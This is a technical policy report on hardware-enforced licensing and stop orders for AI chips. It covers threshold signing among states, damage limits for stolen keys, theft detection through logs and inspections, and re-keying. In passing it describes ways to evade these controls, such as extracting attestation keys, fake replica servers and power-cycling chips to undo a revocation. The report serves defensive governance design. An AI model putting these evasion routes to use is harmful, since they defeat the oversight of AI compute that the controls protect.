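Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a quorum of states could set the rules that chips enforce, or that large training runs could require several states' approval. Each state would then have a say in what the others' chips do, and how much would depend on the number of states that must agree.

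In an expiring-licence design, a high signing threshold protects against theft but makes it easier to stop chips. If four of five states must sign each licence, any two can halt every chip in all five countries by refusing to sign. A thief could cause the same outage by disabling two holders' systems. With a threshold of three, it takes three states to issue a licence or to block one. With a threshold of two, it takes four states to block a licence, but a thief needs to compromise only two holders to issue one. In the guarantee scheme that Petrie and colleagues describe, chips might have to install a firmware update about every three months or stop working, so states that could block an update could have a similar veto.

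Stop orders need a different balance. A false one immediately harms lawful owners, which favours a high threshold, but a genuine one may be urgent, which favours a low one. An authoriser could set the threshold according to how much damage an order can do. For example, any two of five holders might be able to pause chips for 24 hours, while a longer stop would need four. On the earlier figures, too few holders would be available for an urgent pause only 0.003% of the time, and a thief would have a 0.003% chance of gaining the power to order a long stop. The thief would have a 2.3% chance of gaining the power to order a short pause. To prevent the thief from stringing pauses together, the chips should reject a second short pause within, say, a week unless four holders sign it.

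The chip must be able to tell the two kinds of order apart. With a multisignature, it can count the signatures, so the same five public keys can serve both thresholds. A threshold signature looks the same however many holders took part, so the chip would need a separate public key for each kind of order, and the holders would need a separate set of key shares for each.

Rival states may also reject a simple count of signatures, because three allies out of five could outvote the other two every time. The two might insist that every long stop carry a signature from each bloc. A chip could check this with a multisignature by sorting the public keys into two groups. But either bloc could then veto a stop order against its own chips, which may be the order the other bloc most wants.

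### What the holders still share

Five holders with their own shares might all run the same signing program, keep their shares in HSMs from one manufacturer and read requests on the same web page. A flaw in any of these could affect enough holders at once to defeat the threshold. The holders can instead use software from separate teams, HSMs from different makers and independent displays, but this costs more. With threshold signatures, the different programs must still follow the same protocol, so they would all share any mistake in it.

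Splitting a key among several holders does not protect against a flaw in the chip itself. Every chip of a given model contains the same signature-checking circuit, and someone who finds a way to make it accept false signatures, as Google's researchers did with AMD's microcode check, does not need any shares of the key. Ansari makes a related point, calling the guarantee processor a single point of failure in designs that rely on it for all enforcement. Petrie proposes building several types of security block into each chip, with different signature methods and physical layouts, so that one flaw would not unlock everything.

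States that share control would also have to trust the manufacturer, which could add a hidden circuit that bypasses the key holders. Petrie suggests auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design and monitoring the supply chain to every party's satisfaction. Both proposals need cooperation from a chipmaker that may regard its designs as trade secrets.

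In Petrie's 2024 design, the states would also need to split the chipmaker's firmware-signing key, because a thief who had it could replace the licensing key the states shared. Once that key was split, the chipmaker could not issue a routine security update without the states' signatures.

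## How can the damage from one stolen key be limited in advance?

Splitting a key makes theft less likely. An authoriser can also limit the damage from a theft in advance by restricting how many chips each key works on, how long a licence lasts and what a single stop order can do. Most of these limits each help against the theft of only one kind of key, and some make another kind of attack worse.

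### Separate keys for batches, regions and functions

Petrie recommends different authorisation keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key does not unlock them all. Suppose an authoriser divides a million chips into ten batches, and each batch's key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year. The chance that a thief gets at least one key rises from 5% to 40%, and the average number of chips exposed stays at 50,000. But the chance of losing control of all million chips falls from 5% to about one in ten trillion. Separate keys are therefore worthwhile if losing a million chips at once is more than ten times as bad as losing 100,000. That is probably true of a disablement key, because data centres still running could take over some of the work of those that had stopped.

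The chance of losing all ten keys is tiny only if the thefts are independent. If all ten are kept in one building, a single break-in could expose them all, and the chance of losing all ten returns to about 5%. MSI had separate firmware-signing keys that each covered only about two products, but the gang that broke in published all 27 keys together.

A thief with one batch's licensing key would tell customers to buy chips from that batch. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending each customer a random mixture of devices, so that an attacker who has sabotaged a batch cannot buy all of it. The same mixing would help against a stolen licensing key. If 20,000 diverted chips came evenly from ten batches, one key would unlock only 2,000 of them.

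Mixing chips from different sites under one disablement key would be a mistake. A thief with that key could stop a tenth of the chips in every data centre, interrupting large training jobs everywhere until operators removed the stopped chips. If each site had its own disablement key, the thief could stop only that site. A chip can store its licensing and disablement public keys separately, so it could belong to a random group for licensing and to its site's group for disablement. However, a resold chip could still be disabled with its old site's key.

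Regional keys would also let each government license the chips in its own territory, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. A theft from one government would not expose chips meant for other countries. But smugglers would prefer chips meant for the country that guarded its key worst.

Manufacturing limits how many different keys chips can use. In Petrie's 2025 design, the public key is part of the pattern that the factory prints on the chip, so each new key needs at least one new printing mask. Writing the key into one-time memory afterwards would be cheaper, but Petrie avoids this because someone could load the wrong key, by accident or on purpose.

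The design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* keeps the regulator's public key in firmware, so a chipmaker could easily release a different version for each region. But chips in every region would accept the chipmaker's signature on any version. If someone stole the European licensing key, the owner of a chip sold in Asia could install the European firmware and run on forged European licences. To prevent this, the firmware would have to check a region number in the chip's permanent memory.

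An authoriser can also give different powers to different keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) outlines a firmware check that could require different amounts of authorisation for different actions. Aarne and Petrie propose that all the states in an agreement must sign new rules for chips, but that a majority, or even one state, could extend the current rules. A thief who stole one state's key could then at most keep old rules in force. That could still matter if the states had just agreed on stricter rules, because a chip running on an extension would have no record of them.

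### How long a licence should last

Short licences limit how long someone can use a licence they should not have. If a front company obtains a 30-day licence by fraud, its chips can run for up to a month after the authoriser discovers the deception. With a one-day licence, they stop within a day. But short licences do not limit the damage from a stolen licensing key, because the thief can sign a new licence whenever the old one expires.

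Shorter licences also leave less time for repairs when the authoriser cannot issue new ones. The table shows the effect of a ten-day outage on a million chips, assuming that the chips run continuously, owners renew only when a licence runs out, and expiry times are evenly spread. The last column uses the October rental price of $2.74 an hour.

| Licence length | Longest a chip runs after the authoriser refuses renewal | Chips idle by the end of the outage | Average time lost per chip | Rental value lost |
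|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | All | 9.5 days | $625 million |
| 7 days | 7 days | All | 6.5 days | $427 million |
| 30 days | 30 days | One-third | 1.7 days | $110 million |

Owners would do better to renew early. If each chip received a day's allowance every day and always held between ten and eleven days' worth, a ten-day outage would stop none of them, and a chip the authoriser refused to renew would stop within eleven days. This is better than a 30-day licence in both respects, but it requires daily contact with the authoriser, which would be awkward for a data centre with no outside connection. In the 2025 design, a power cut would also erase the reserve.

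That design would need a ceiling on the allowance. Each valid licence adds to what a security block already has, and Petrie does not mention an upper limit, so an intruder who controlled the signing service could load one licence after another onto a diverted chip. Twenty-six seven-day licences per block would cover half a year. For 20,000 chips with a thousand blocks each, that would take 520 million signatures, or about six hours at 23,000 a second. The fresh nonce prevents the intruder from storing signed licences for later, but not from building up an allowance inside the chip. A ceiling of eleven days would prevent that build-up, though it would not restrain a thief who had copied the key.

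A ceiling would not help in the 2024 design, because an owner can store licences outside the chip. Short licences may also not be possible in that design on existing chips. Petrie estimates that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits for recording used licences. If each licence used one bit, a chip with 100 unused bits would need licences lasting about 18 days each to cover five years. Daily licences over the same period would need more than 1,800 bits.

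In both designs, the allowance measures work, not calendar time. A chip that is on but idle uses its allowance more slowly, so someone expecting a halt could save part of it.

The damage also depends on what a chip can still do after its licence expires. Under RAND's fallback, chips would run at 1% of full speed. Aarne and Petrie consider a more selective fallback, in which chips would always allow any computation in a small enough cluster, along with some approved work, such as running models that authorities had confirmed to be safe. A hospital's scan-reading system could then keep running through an outage, the theft of a disablement key or the destruction of the licensing key. They expect this to be very hard to build into early versions. The authoriser also could not stop an approved model that later proved dangerous.

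### Limits on stop orders

Chips in a stop-command design could reject orders that are too sudden, too broad or too destructive. Each restriction would also slow or weaken a genuine order.

A chip could warn its owner when a stop order arrived and wait 24 hours before obeying it. A false order would do little harm if the authoriser used a different key to cancel it in that time. But in a real emergency, a dangerous system would run for another day, and its operator would have time to copy the model elsewhere. The authoriser could avoid this delay in emergencies by reserving immediate stops for orders signed by several key holders. The chip would also have to keep a pending order stored through a power loss, or an owner could cancel the order by restarting the chip.

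A cap on the number of chips in one order achieves little alone, because a thief can sign another order. Someone has to count the orders over time, and a single chip cannot do this because it cannot detect how many others have stopped. Britain already keeps such counts for its smart electricity and gas meters. Energy suppliers send commands to the meters through a central network company. Under Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures*, each supplier declares how many commands of each type it expects to send in a given period. The network company holds any excess commands in its own systems instead of sending them to the meters, according to Smart Energy Code Company. Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection* also provides for counts across all suppliers, which could reveal an attack spread over several of them.

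Critical commands have a default limit of zero a day, so a supplier cannot send any until it declares a higher number. For first-generation meters, Smart DCC, the network company, defines a critical instruction as one that could affect the energy supply. Raising a limit can take up to 72 hours, or 24 if the supplier justifies a fast-track request. Releasing commands already held back can take another 24 hours after the supplier asks.

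Judging by these times, an authoriser that could normally stop 1,000 chips a day and suddenly needed to stop 100,000 might lose a day getting permission to exceed its cap. The cap would fail if a thief could send orders directly to the chips. To prevent this, each chip would have to require signatures from both the authoriser and the company that counts the orders, so that a thief would need both keys.

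An order could also slow chips without stopping them. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested this by simulating an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, running language models with parts of its memory system restricted. Cutting a shared memory cache to one-eighth of its capacity reduced performance by 80% while the language model processed a prompt, but hardly affected its generation of an answer. Making the same cache eight times slower to respond slowed answer generation far more than prompt processing. When they applied such limits during a run, performance settled within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a thousandth of a second.

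Slowing chips instead of shutting them down would give investigators time. Ma and Forzani object that a full shutdown disrupts harmless work and creates a single point of failure. But a throttle controlled by an outside authority needs a cryptographically validated trigger, so a thief could steal its key too. If the thief slowed a million chips by 80% for a week, the loss would be about $368 million, compared with $460 million for a complete stop. Limiting each key to a slight slowdown would protect owners much better. In a real emergency, though, even an 80% slowdown would only delay a dangerous job, and one with a day left to run would finish in five days.

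Ma and Forzani also mention a trigger inside the chip that would recognise dangerous behaviour without an outside signal. Such a trigger would leave no disablement key to steal, but it depends on progress in understanding what AI models do internally.

A local override would let someone at the data centre restart the chips after a stop order, perhaps with a physical switch that works for 72 hours. A thief abroad could not keep the site shut. But the owner may be the person a genuine order is meant to stop. Giving the switch to a local inspector would solve that problem, but lawful owners would have to wait for the inspector to arrive.

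Other governments could provide a similar override in a licensing scheme. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to run a chip, so disabling it would require all of them to refuse. Neither a single government nor a thief with its key could then stop anyone's chips. But a thief with any one of the keys could run diverted chips. If five states each had an independent 5% chance of theft, the chance of losing at least one key would be 23%. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out in detail how states would share the power to disable chips.

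A ban on permanent damage is the easiest of these limits to justify because, on the earlier illustrative figures, replacing a million destroyed chips would cost more than 50 times as much as a week's outage. The ban must also cover less obvious ways of causing permanent damage. In Petrie's alternative block, the permanent licence counter has room for only about 2,000 licences, so someone with the licensing key could load 2,000 tiny licences onto a lawful owner's chip and leave it unable to accept another. A minimum time between licences would prevent this.

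The ban would matter most if an enemy was about to capture a data centre. The authoriser could stop the chips but not destroy them, and the enemy could restart them if it obtained the right key. Staff at the site could still destroy the chips by hand.

### Secrets unique to each block

Petrie's back-up security blocks replace public-key signatures with shared secrets. In one version, each block and the authoriser hold the same 256-bit secret. The block generates a nonce, and the authoriser encrypts it with the secret to produce a licence that only that block will accept.

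Another version uses no cryptography. Each block holds 10,000 secret bits, and its nonce selects 50 that the licence must reveal. Petrie allows for about 100 monthly licences over five years, which would expose at most half the bits. An attacker would then have to guess about 25 unknown bits for the next licence. At one guess a second, trying every combination would take about a year. But an attacker who could get a new nonce for each guess could succeed much sooner, because some nonces would select mostly bits that earlier licences had revealed. The average chance of success would be 0.75⁵⁰ per guess, or one in 1.8 million. With a one-second delay for each nonce and another for each check, guessing one block's monthly licence would take about six weeks.

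Both versions protect well against someone who takes a chip apart, provided that every block has a different secret. Extracting one secret then unlocks only one of the thousand blocks on that chip and none on any other. However, the authoriser needs a copy of every secret, and a million chips with a thousand blocks each have a billion secrets. These fill 32 gigabytes at 256 bits each, or 1.25 terabytes at 10,000 bits each. A thief could copy the smaller store onto a memory stick or the larger one onto a portable drive, and then license all million chips.

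The authoriser could encrypt the store, or calculate each block's secret from a master key and the block's number, but a single key would then protect all the secrets again. Petrie would write the secrets into the chips at a trusted facility, which would have to send copies to the authoriser. A thief could intercept those copies on the way, as GCHQ did with SIM keys.

These blocks would protect better against key theft if they were added to the main design than if they replaced it. If 100 of a chip's thousand blocks used shared secrets, a thief with the ECDSA licensing key could not activate those 100, and the chip's calculations would fail. The store of 256-bit secrets would shrink to 3.2 gigabytes, and a separate organisation could keep it, so a thief would have to steal from both organisations. But losing either the licensing key or the store would stop every chip.

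### Which measures limit which thefts

The table assumes that the chip's circuits enforce the limits. If firmware enforces them, a thief with the firmware-signing key can remove them.

| Measure | Stolen licensing key | Stolen disablement key | Licensing key destroyed or service blocked | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys at separate sites | Frees one group of chips | Stops one group | Stops one group | More keys to guard and a higher chance that a thief gets one |
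| Short licences | No limit on a copied key | No effect | Chips stop sooner | Little time for repairs |
| Daily renewal with an eleven-day ceiling | Limits brief misuse of the signing service, but not a copied key | No effect | Chips run for at least ten days if they keep power | A refused chip may run for eleven days |
| Approved work always allowed | No effect | Approved work continues | Approved work continues | Authoriser cannot stop that work |
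| 24-hour delay | No effect | Authoriser can cancel a false order | No effect | A dangerous system gets another day |
| Daily cap with a second signature | No effect | Limits how many chips stop each day | No effect | Raising the cap may take a day |
| Slowing by up to 80% | No effect | Chips keep at least a fifth of their speed | No effect | A dangerous job continues slowly |
| Local override | No effect | Site can restart | No effect | A guilty owner can restart too |
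| No permanent damage | No effect | Chips can recover | No effect | An enemy may reuse captured chips |
| Unique secrets in every block | No licensing key to steal, but a copied store frees every chip | No effect | Losing the store stops every chip | A large new store to guard |
| Two types of block with separate keepers | Thief must also copy the store | No effect | Losing either the key or the store stops every chip | Two organisations must stay in service |

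## How would anyone notice that a key had been stolen?

Limits like these reduce the damage from a theft but do not reveal it. The defences that Petrie lists against theft of the licensing key (a quorum of holders, HSMs, guarded buildings and separate keys for separate batches) do not reveal it either. If a thief gets past them, the forged licences carry genuine signatures, and hidden chips send no reports.

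The use of a stolen disablement key would be obvious because chips would shut down, but the shutdown alone would not show whether a thief, an insider or a fault caused it. Evidence of theft has to come from something other than the signature, such as the authoriser's records, a public log or the chips themselves.

### Comparing licences with the authoriser's records

If an authoriser records every licence it signs, a forged licence will be missing from the records. Counting the signatures its HSMs make would expose misuse of the signing service, but not use of a copied key, because the thief signs with it elsewhere. To catch a copied key, someone must obtain a licence that a chip has used and check it against the records.

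Petrie's 2024 firmware design leaves some evidence on the chip, which permanently stores the highest licence number it has used. If the authoriser has issued a chip with licences 1 to 40 and an inspector finds the number 63 in its memory, someone else must have signed at least one licence. A careful thief could avoid this mismatch by forging a second licence 40 with a much larger allowance and loading it in place of the genuine one. To expose the substitution, the chip would have to keep a digest of each licence it accepted, and existing chips may not have enough secure memory for that.

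In the main 2025 design, the allowance disappears when the chip loses power, and the blocks keep no permanent record of their licences. The alternative block would be much more useful to an inspector because it permanently records each licence it accepts by burning a bit. If a block has accepted 900 licences and the authoriser has issued 850 for it, at least 50 came from someone else. Using a forged licence in place of a genuine one would gain the thief nothing, because each licence adds the same fixed amount to the allowance.

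Investigators could also pose as smugglers and buy a forged licence, without having to find the chip it was meant for. If licences expire, a diverted chip that is still running long after its last genuine licence ran out is evidence that something has failed. If the chip's latest licence has a valid signature but is missing from the records, that suggests the key was compromised. An invalid signature suggests that the chip's signature check is faulty, as it was in AMD's processors.

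The same comparison would help explain a mass shutdown if each chip stored the last order it obeyed.

| What investigators find on the stopped chips | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A valid stop order that is missing from the records | Someone copied the key, or altered the records |
| A valid order in the records, but no approval for it | An intruder or insider misused the signing service |
| A valid order with a recorded approval | A genuine decision, a corrupt approver or a deceived one |
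| No stop order, and no licence allowance left | Licences did not arrive |
| No stop order, and some allowance left | A fault, or doctored firmware |

All of this depends on records that the thief cannot change, which is another reason to keep independent logs of the HSMs' work.

### Public logs and witnesses

An authoriser that keeps its records private could secretly license a favoured government's chips and leave those licences out. Websites faced a similar problem with certificate authorities, and the remedy was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Anyone can add certificates to these logs, but nobody should be able to remove them. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe an experimental second version of the system in *RFC 9162*. They intend browsers to eventually refuse any certificate that is not in a log, and note that the same method could record any kind of data.

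The log is a hash tree, the structure suggested earlier for signing many nonces at once, and its operator signs the top digest. To prove that a licence is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring digest at each level, and the chip checks that hashing its own licence with these in turn gives the signed top digest. The proof needs at most three digests for a log of seven entries and about 40 for a trillion entries, or 1,280 bytes if each digest has 32 bytes.

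A second kind of proof lets an auditor who saved yesterday's top digest confirm that today's log begins with all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. The proof also needs only about 40 digests for a log of a trillion entries.

If chips accepted a licence only with proof that it was in the log, a thief with the licensing key would have to publish each forged licence before using it. The chip would still run, but the authoriser could find the unfamiliar entry within hours. This works even with random nonces, since the authoriser can compare the logged nonces with those it has signed. It also works for hidden chips that no auditor can visit, because the chip itself checks for the proof.

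The thief's best way to avoid detection would be to show the diverted chips a version of the log that contains the forged licences, and the public a version that does not. A dishonest log operator could do this, as could a thief who had also stolen the log's signing key. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that different people could be shown different versions of a log, but their document does not cover the remedy.

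One remedy is to appoint witnesses, independent organisations that each keep a record of the last top digest they signed. Before signing a new one, a witness demands proof that the new log extends the old. Chips would accept a top digest only if enough witnesses had signed it. If the rule were three of five, one dishonest witness could sign both versions of the log while the operator showed each version to two of the honest ones. With four of five, any two sets of signers share at least three members, so the deception would need at least three dishonest witnesses. But the system would be less reliable, because two unavailable witnesses could block a new digest, just as two unavailable holders can block a key that needs four of its five holders to sign.

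An offline chip can check all of this if someone brings it the licence, the proof and the witnesses' signatures on a memory stick. It needs the public keys of the log and the witnesses, and a circuit that can check the extra signatures. It cannot find out whether anyone has since objected to the entry. The chip should also require the full proof. Browsers can accept a signed promise that a certificate will appear in the log because somebody can check later whether the operator kept the promise, but a chip that never goes online cannot do this.

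At two billion licences a day, the log would pass a trillion entries in under 17 months, and a chip with a thousand blocks would need more than a megabyte of proofs at each renewal. Logging only stop orders and the certificates for issuing keys at first would involve much less data, since there might be only a few of these a year. That would expose a thief who used the root key or the disablement key, but not one who had copied an issuing key.

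Publishing full licences would also reveal how many chips each company runs. To avoid this, the log could contain only digests of the licences. Auditors could then pick entries at random and require the authoriser to produce the licence behind each one.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the chips inspectors can reach are running on forged licences, perhaps because their owners have ignored an order to halt training. If inspectors choose *n* chips at random from a large population, and a share *f* of it uses forged licences, the chance of finding at least one is

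P(detection) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With *f* = 2% and *n* = 150, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. The result is almost the same for a population of 100,000 chips as for one of ten million.

| Share of chips on forged licences | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one | Inspections for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The figures in the table are based on the assumption that an inspector always recognises a forged licence. If thieves hide the forgeries well enough that inspectors miss half of the ones they check, a 2% share is as hard to find as a 1% share would otherwise be, and the sample must double.

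*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calculates a related sample size for detecting large training runs. Its proposed chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model held in their memory, which inspectors could compare with the owner's declared training runs. Inspectors would need to examine about 6,000 out of ten million chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations within 30 days of its end. The 20,000 diverted chips in the earlier example could complete a run of about that size in 180 days.

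Both calculations fail for chips that are not on the inspectors' list. If 20,000 chips on forged licences sit in an undeclared building, inspecting every declared chip will find none of them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that inspectors can confirm which chips are present only if they have a record of which should be. The Commerce Department's current records mostly show cumulative shipments rather than what each site holds today.

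With a good register, inspectors could look for missing chips as well as false licences. If 20,000 of a million registered chips (2%) have gone to a secret site, a random sample of 150 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Avellar and Grunewald propose giving owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the selected chips to an American embassy or similar office. A missing chip would give investigators a reason to find out whether it was running, and how, though it would not prove that anyone had stolen a key.

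Smugglers could respond by reporting the chips as scrapped. In a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a research centre physically replaced about 0.45% of its Nvidia chips each year. At that rate, 4,500 out of a million chips would be discarded annually, enough to hide the loss of 20,000 in under five years if nobody checked. The register should therefore list a chip as scrapped only after an inspector has seen it destroyed.

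Smugglers can also show inspectors fake equipment. American prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro helped to smuggle servers to China and set out non-working replicas, with copied serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and, if time allows, verifying a running chip's identity cryptographically.

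Investigators need other clues to find chips that were never on the register. Ansari notes that heat seen from above can reveal an undeclared data centre and electricity use can reveal heavy computing. But power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from weather simulation, and he found no published study of how often they raise false alarms. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds interviews and tips from informants. A secret site with 20,000 chips would need builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might reveal it.

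### When a chip's own report is false

Remote attestation would be much cheaper than visiting data centres. Each chip could sign a report of the licences it had used, as chips monitored by Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already do for their firmware. The authoriser could then check reports from a million chips against its records every day. However, someone who extracts the secret attestation key from a chip can sign a false report that matches those records.

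In October 2025, researchers showed that they could extract such keys from Intel and AMD server processors, including those in fully updated machines that still counted as trusted, according to The Hacker News (2025). They could also use the stolen keys to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing protections and run AI work without them. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix.

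AMD designed its processors to use a different attestation key for each firmware version, so that updating the firmware should restore trust in a compromised machine. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reported a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind those keys from one generation of AMD server processors. An attacker who has a machine's root secret can also produce its keys for later firmware versions, so an update would not restore trust in that machine's reports.

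These results concern general-purpose processors that sit beside AI chips, and the reports do not describe anyone extracting a key from an Nvidia AI chip. They still matter to an authoriser because a data centre's owner physically possesses the equipment for years. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that manufacturers designed today's secure components against different threats, and that using them for governance would make them more attractive targets.

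Location checks have the same weakness. Avellar and Grunewald describe a method in which trusted servers time a chip's signed replies, since a distant chip cannot answer as quickly as a near one. But if smugglers extracted the chip's key, they could leave an ordinary computer in the approved data centre to answer for the chip, and use the chip elsewhere.

Attestation is good evidence unless owners have attacked their own equipment, so it is weak evidence about the owners with the most reason to do that. Random inspections can make it more useful. If an inspector opens 150 machines with clean reports and finds a chip missing or altered, the authoriser has caught both a diversion and a false report. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to leave evidence of tampering, as nuclear safeguards do, rather than to make tampering impossible. Contradictions in the register, such as reports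 from two places under one chip identity, can be part of that evidence.

### False alarms

Some mismatches will have innocent causes, such as a server that crashed before saving a record or an inspector who misread a serial number. Suppose one licence in 100,000 lacks a record for reasons like these. Under the 2024 design, a million chips use about 130,000 licences a day, so a full comparison would produce one or two false alarms daily, which staff could investigate. At two billion licences a day, it would produce 20,000 false alarms daily.

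Sampling has a similar problem, because methods based on random samples may struggle to tell small violations from statistical noise (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). Suppose that each inspection of a properly licensed chip has a 0.1% chance of wrongly suggesting a forged licence. A round of 150 inspections would then have a 14% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Suppose also that, before the round, there was a 5% chance that someone had stolen the key and was using it on 2% of the chips. An alarm would raise that chance to only about 27%.

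A follow-up check can settle most of these cases with little effort if the inspector has kept a copy of the suspicious licence. Staff can check its signature with separate software and search the backup records. If the signature is valid and no record exists anywhere, either the authoriser signed the licence and lost every record of it or somebody else used the key, and both would be serious. A licence number alone, copied from a chip's memory, proves much less because there is no signature to check.

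### Who needs to know

The people who control the key should not investigate an alarm, since one of them may be the thief. Investigators should be able to examine the records without the signing staff's permission.

Whether to tell chip owners immediately depends on which key may have been stolen. Owners can protect themselves from a stolen disablement key by blocking the routes by which stop orders arrive, so they need to hear within hours, even though a warning might prompt the thief to use the key before they can do so. They can do little about a stolen licensing key, and a public announcement would encourage the thief to sign as many licences as possible while they still worked. In that case, the authoriser could reasonably tell only the chipmaker and the governments involved for the few days it takes to confirm the theft and prepare a replacement. A longer silence is hard to defend.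 DigiNotar kept its break-in quiet while an attacker used a false certificate to intercept the traffic of Google users, mostly in Iran.

The organisations involved also need to agree beforehand on who will monitor for misuse. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) is draft guidance for US government agencies that use cloud services. According to Biometric Update, it makes agencies responsible for monitoring misuse of login tokens even though the cloud provider runs the service that issues them, and warns that mismatched expectations have repeatedly left gaps. A regulator that signs licences and a chipmaker that distributes them could leave the same gap if each assumes the other is comparing licences with the records.

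### When to declare a key compromised

The authoriser should usually re-key without waiting to be certain that a key was stolen. If re-keying costs *C*, and leaving a stolen key in use would cost a further *L*, re-keying is worthwhile when the probability of theft is greater than *C*/*L*. Suppose re-keying costs $20 million, an illustrative figure, and would stop the thief from using 20,000 chips for 180 days, which would cost $237 million to rent. The threshold is then about 8%, so the 27% suspicion in the earlier example would be enough. The threshold would be lower still if the authoriser counted the danger of what someone might train on the chips.

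A short investigation before replacing a licensing key can still be worthwhile. At the same rental value, three more days of forged licences would cost about $4 million, much less than an unnecessary replacement. A thief with a disablement key might need only those three days, so in that case the authoriser should start replacing the key while it investigates.

Officials who would have to admit to losing a key will be tempted to keep looking for an innocent explanation. The authoriser can guard against this by setting the rules in advance and giving the decision to someone who did not hold the key. Three kinds of evidence should be enough on their own:

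- a licence or order with a valid signature that appears in no record, after a search of the backups
- a missing HSM or backup copy, or signs that someone has opened one
- proof that an intruder controlled a machine on which the key was readable, even if nobody has seen a forged signature

If the evidence is weaker, such as a tip from an informant or a mismatch that staff cannot recheck, the authoriser should treat the key as stolen unless investigators find an innocent explanation within, say, 72 hours. A missing chip should start an investigation into diversion, but should not trigger re-keying unless there is also reason to think the chip is running.

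If an intruder misused the signing service but could not copy the key, the authoriser can remove the intruder and keep the key, provided it is confident that the key never left the HSM and that no forged licences remain in storage. If it is unsure of either, it should replace the key.

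## Can chips already in use be given new keys?

Re-keying makes deployed chips accept a new key and reject the old one. An authoriser can re-key a chip only if the chip's design allows for another key and whoever holds the chip installs the change. Petrie's 2024 firmware design allows for another key, but his 2025 design does not, because its public key is hardwired. The holder's cooperation matters most after a licensing key is stolen, because the holders of diverted chips then have good reason to refuse the change.

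### The steps in order

Suppose a thief has copied the issuing key that signs everyday licences, and the chips store the public half of an offline root key. The steps below follow how engineers replace keys on the internet and in servers.

1. Secure the root key. Staff inspect its HSM, seals and logs, and remove the intruder from the signing network, since otherwise the thief could copy the replacement too.
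2. Certify a new issuing key. Staff create it in an HSM that the intruder could not have reached. The root key then signs a certificate with a generation number one higher than the last.
3. Deliver the certificate. It can travel with the next licence, so most connected chips would have it within days.
4. Confirm receipt. Each chip's next licence request includes the highest generation it accepts.
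5. Revoke the old key. Another message signed by the root tells chips to reject every lower generation.
6. Block rollback. Each chip burns the new minimum generation into fuses, so that nobody can restore its trust in the old key by reloading old software or cutting the power.
7. Deal with chips that missed the change. Some will have been in storage, in transit or under repair. Their owners must be able to load the new certificate even after the last licence has run out.

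Without a root key, the authoriser would have to introduce the new key in a message signed with the stolen one. The thief could send an equally valid message introducing their own key.

### Why the old key should keep working for a while

Revoking a licensing key too early can stop chips whose owners have done nothing wrong. If the authoriser signs only with the new key before a chip has received the certificate for that key, the chip rejects every licence that arrives. The same happens if a chip permanently stops accepting the old key before it has a working replacement. In both cases, the chip halts when its allowance runs out.

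If the authoriser switched to the new key when 95% of a million chips had confirmed receipt, the other 50,000 would stop once their licences ran out, at a cost of about $3.3 million a day at the rental price used earlier. Switching early would not hinder the thief, because the diverted chips never received the revocation. The authoriser should therefore sign with both keys for some weeks or months and send each chip a licence it can accept. Continuing to sign with the stolen key gives the thief no new power.

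The period when chips accept both the old and new keys still has to end. Once a chip stops accepting the stolen key, the thief can't use that key on it, even if smugglers later divert the chip.

After the theft of a disablement key, the authoriser should revoke the key first. Chips keep running unless they receive a stop order, so early revocation does not shut any down, while every day of delay gives the thief another chance to shut down data centres. A chip that misses the new key also keeps running, but the authoriser cannot stop it until someone updates it. Some owners might prefer that, since they would want protection from the thief but might also be glad to escape the authoriser's control. A single signed update should therefore remove the old disablement key and install the new one, so that an owner cannot accept the removal without the replacement.

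### What the silicon permits

If the public key hardwired into Petrie's 2025 design belonged to an offline root, the authoriser could certify new issuing keys for as long as the chips lasted. Making the chips reject an old issuing key would be harder. The blocks in his main design have no permanent memory, so they would lose any record of a revocation when the power went off. The holder of a diverted chip could make it accept a stolen key again by switching it off and on.

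Petrie's alternative block has one-time memory that could record the revocation, but he notes that writing to this memory depends on a high-voltage source outside the block, which someone might disable. The block would need to check that the memory's fuse had burned before it switched its task back on.

Some security components for servers allow a fixed number of key changes. One is Caliptra, an open design for the part of a data-centre chip that checks firmware at start-up. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project, and the CHIPS Alliance, an industry group, publishes its specifications. The manufacturer burns a fingerprint of its whole list of public keys into the chip's fuses, and the list itself arrives with the firmware. When the chip starts, permanent code computes the list's fingerprint and stops if it differs from the one in the fuses. Otherwise, the code selects a key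 that the fuses have not marked as revoked.

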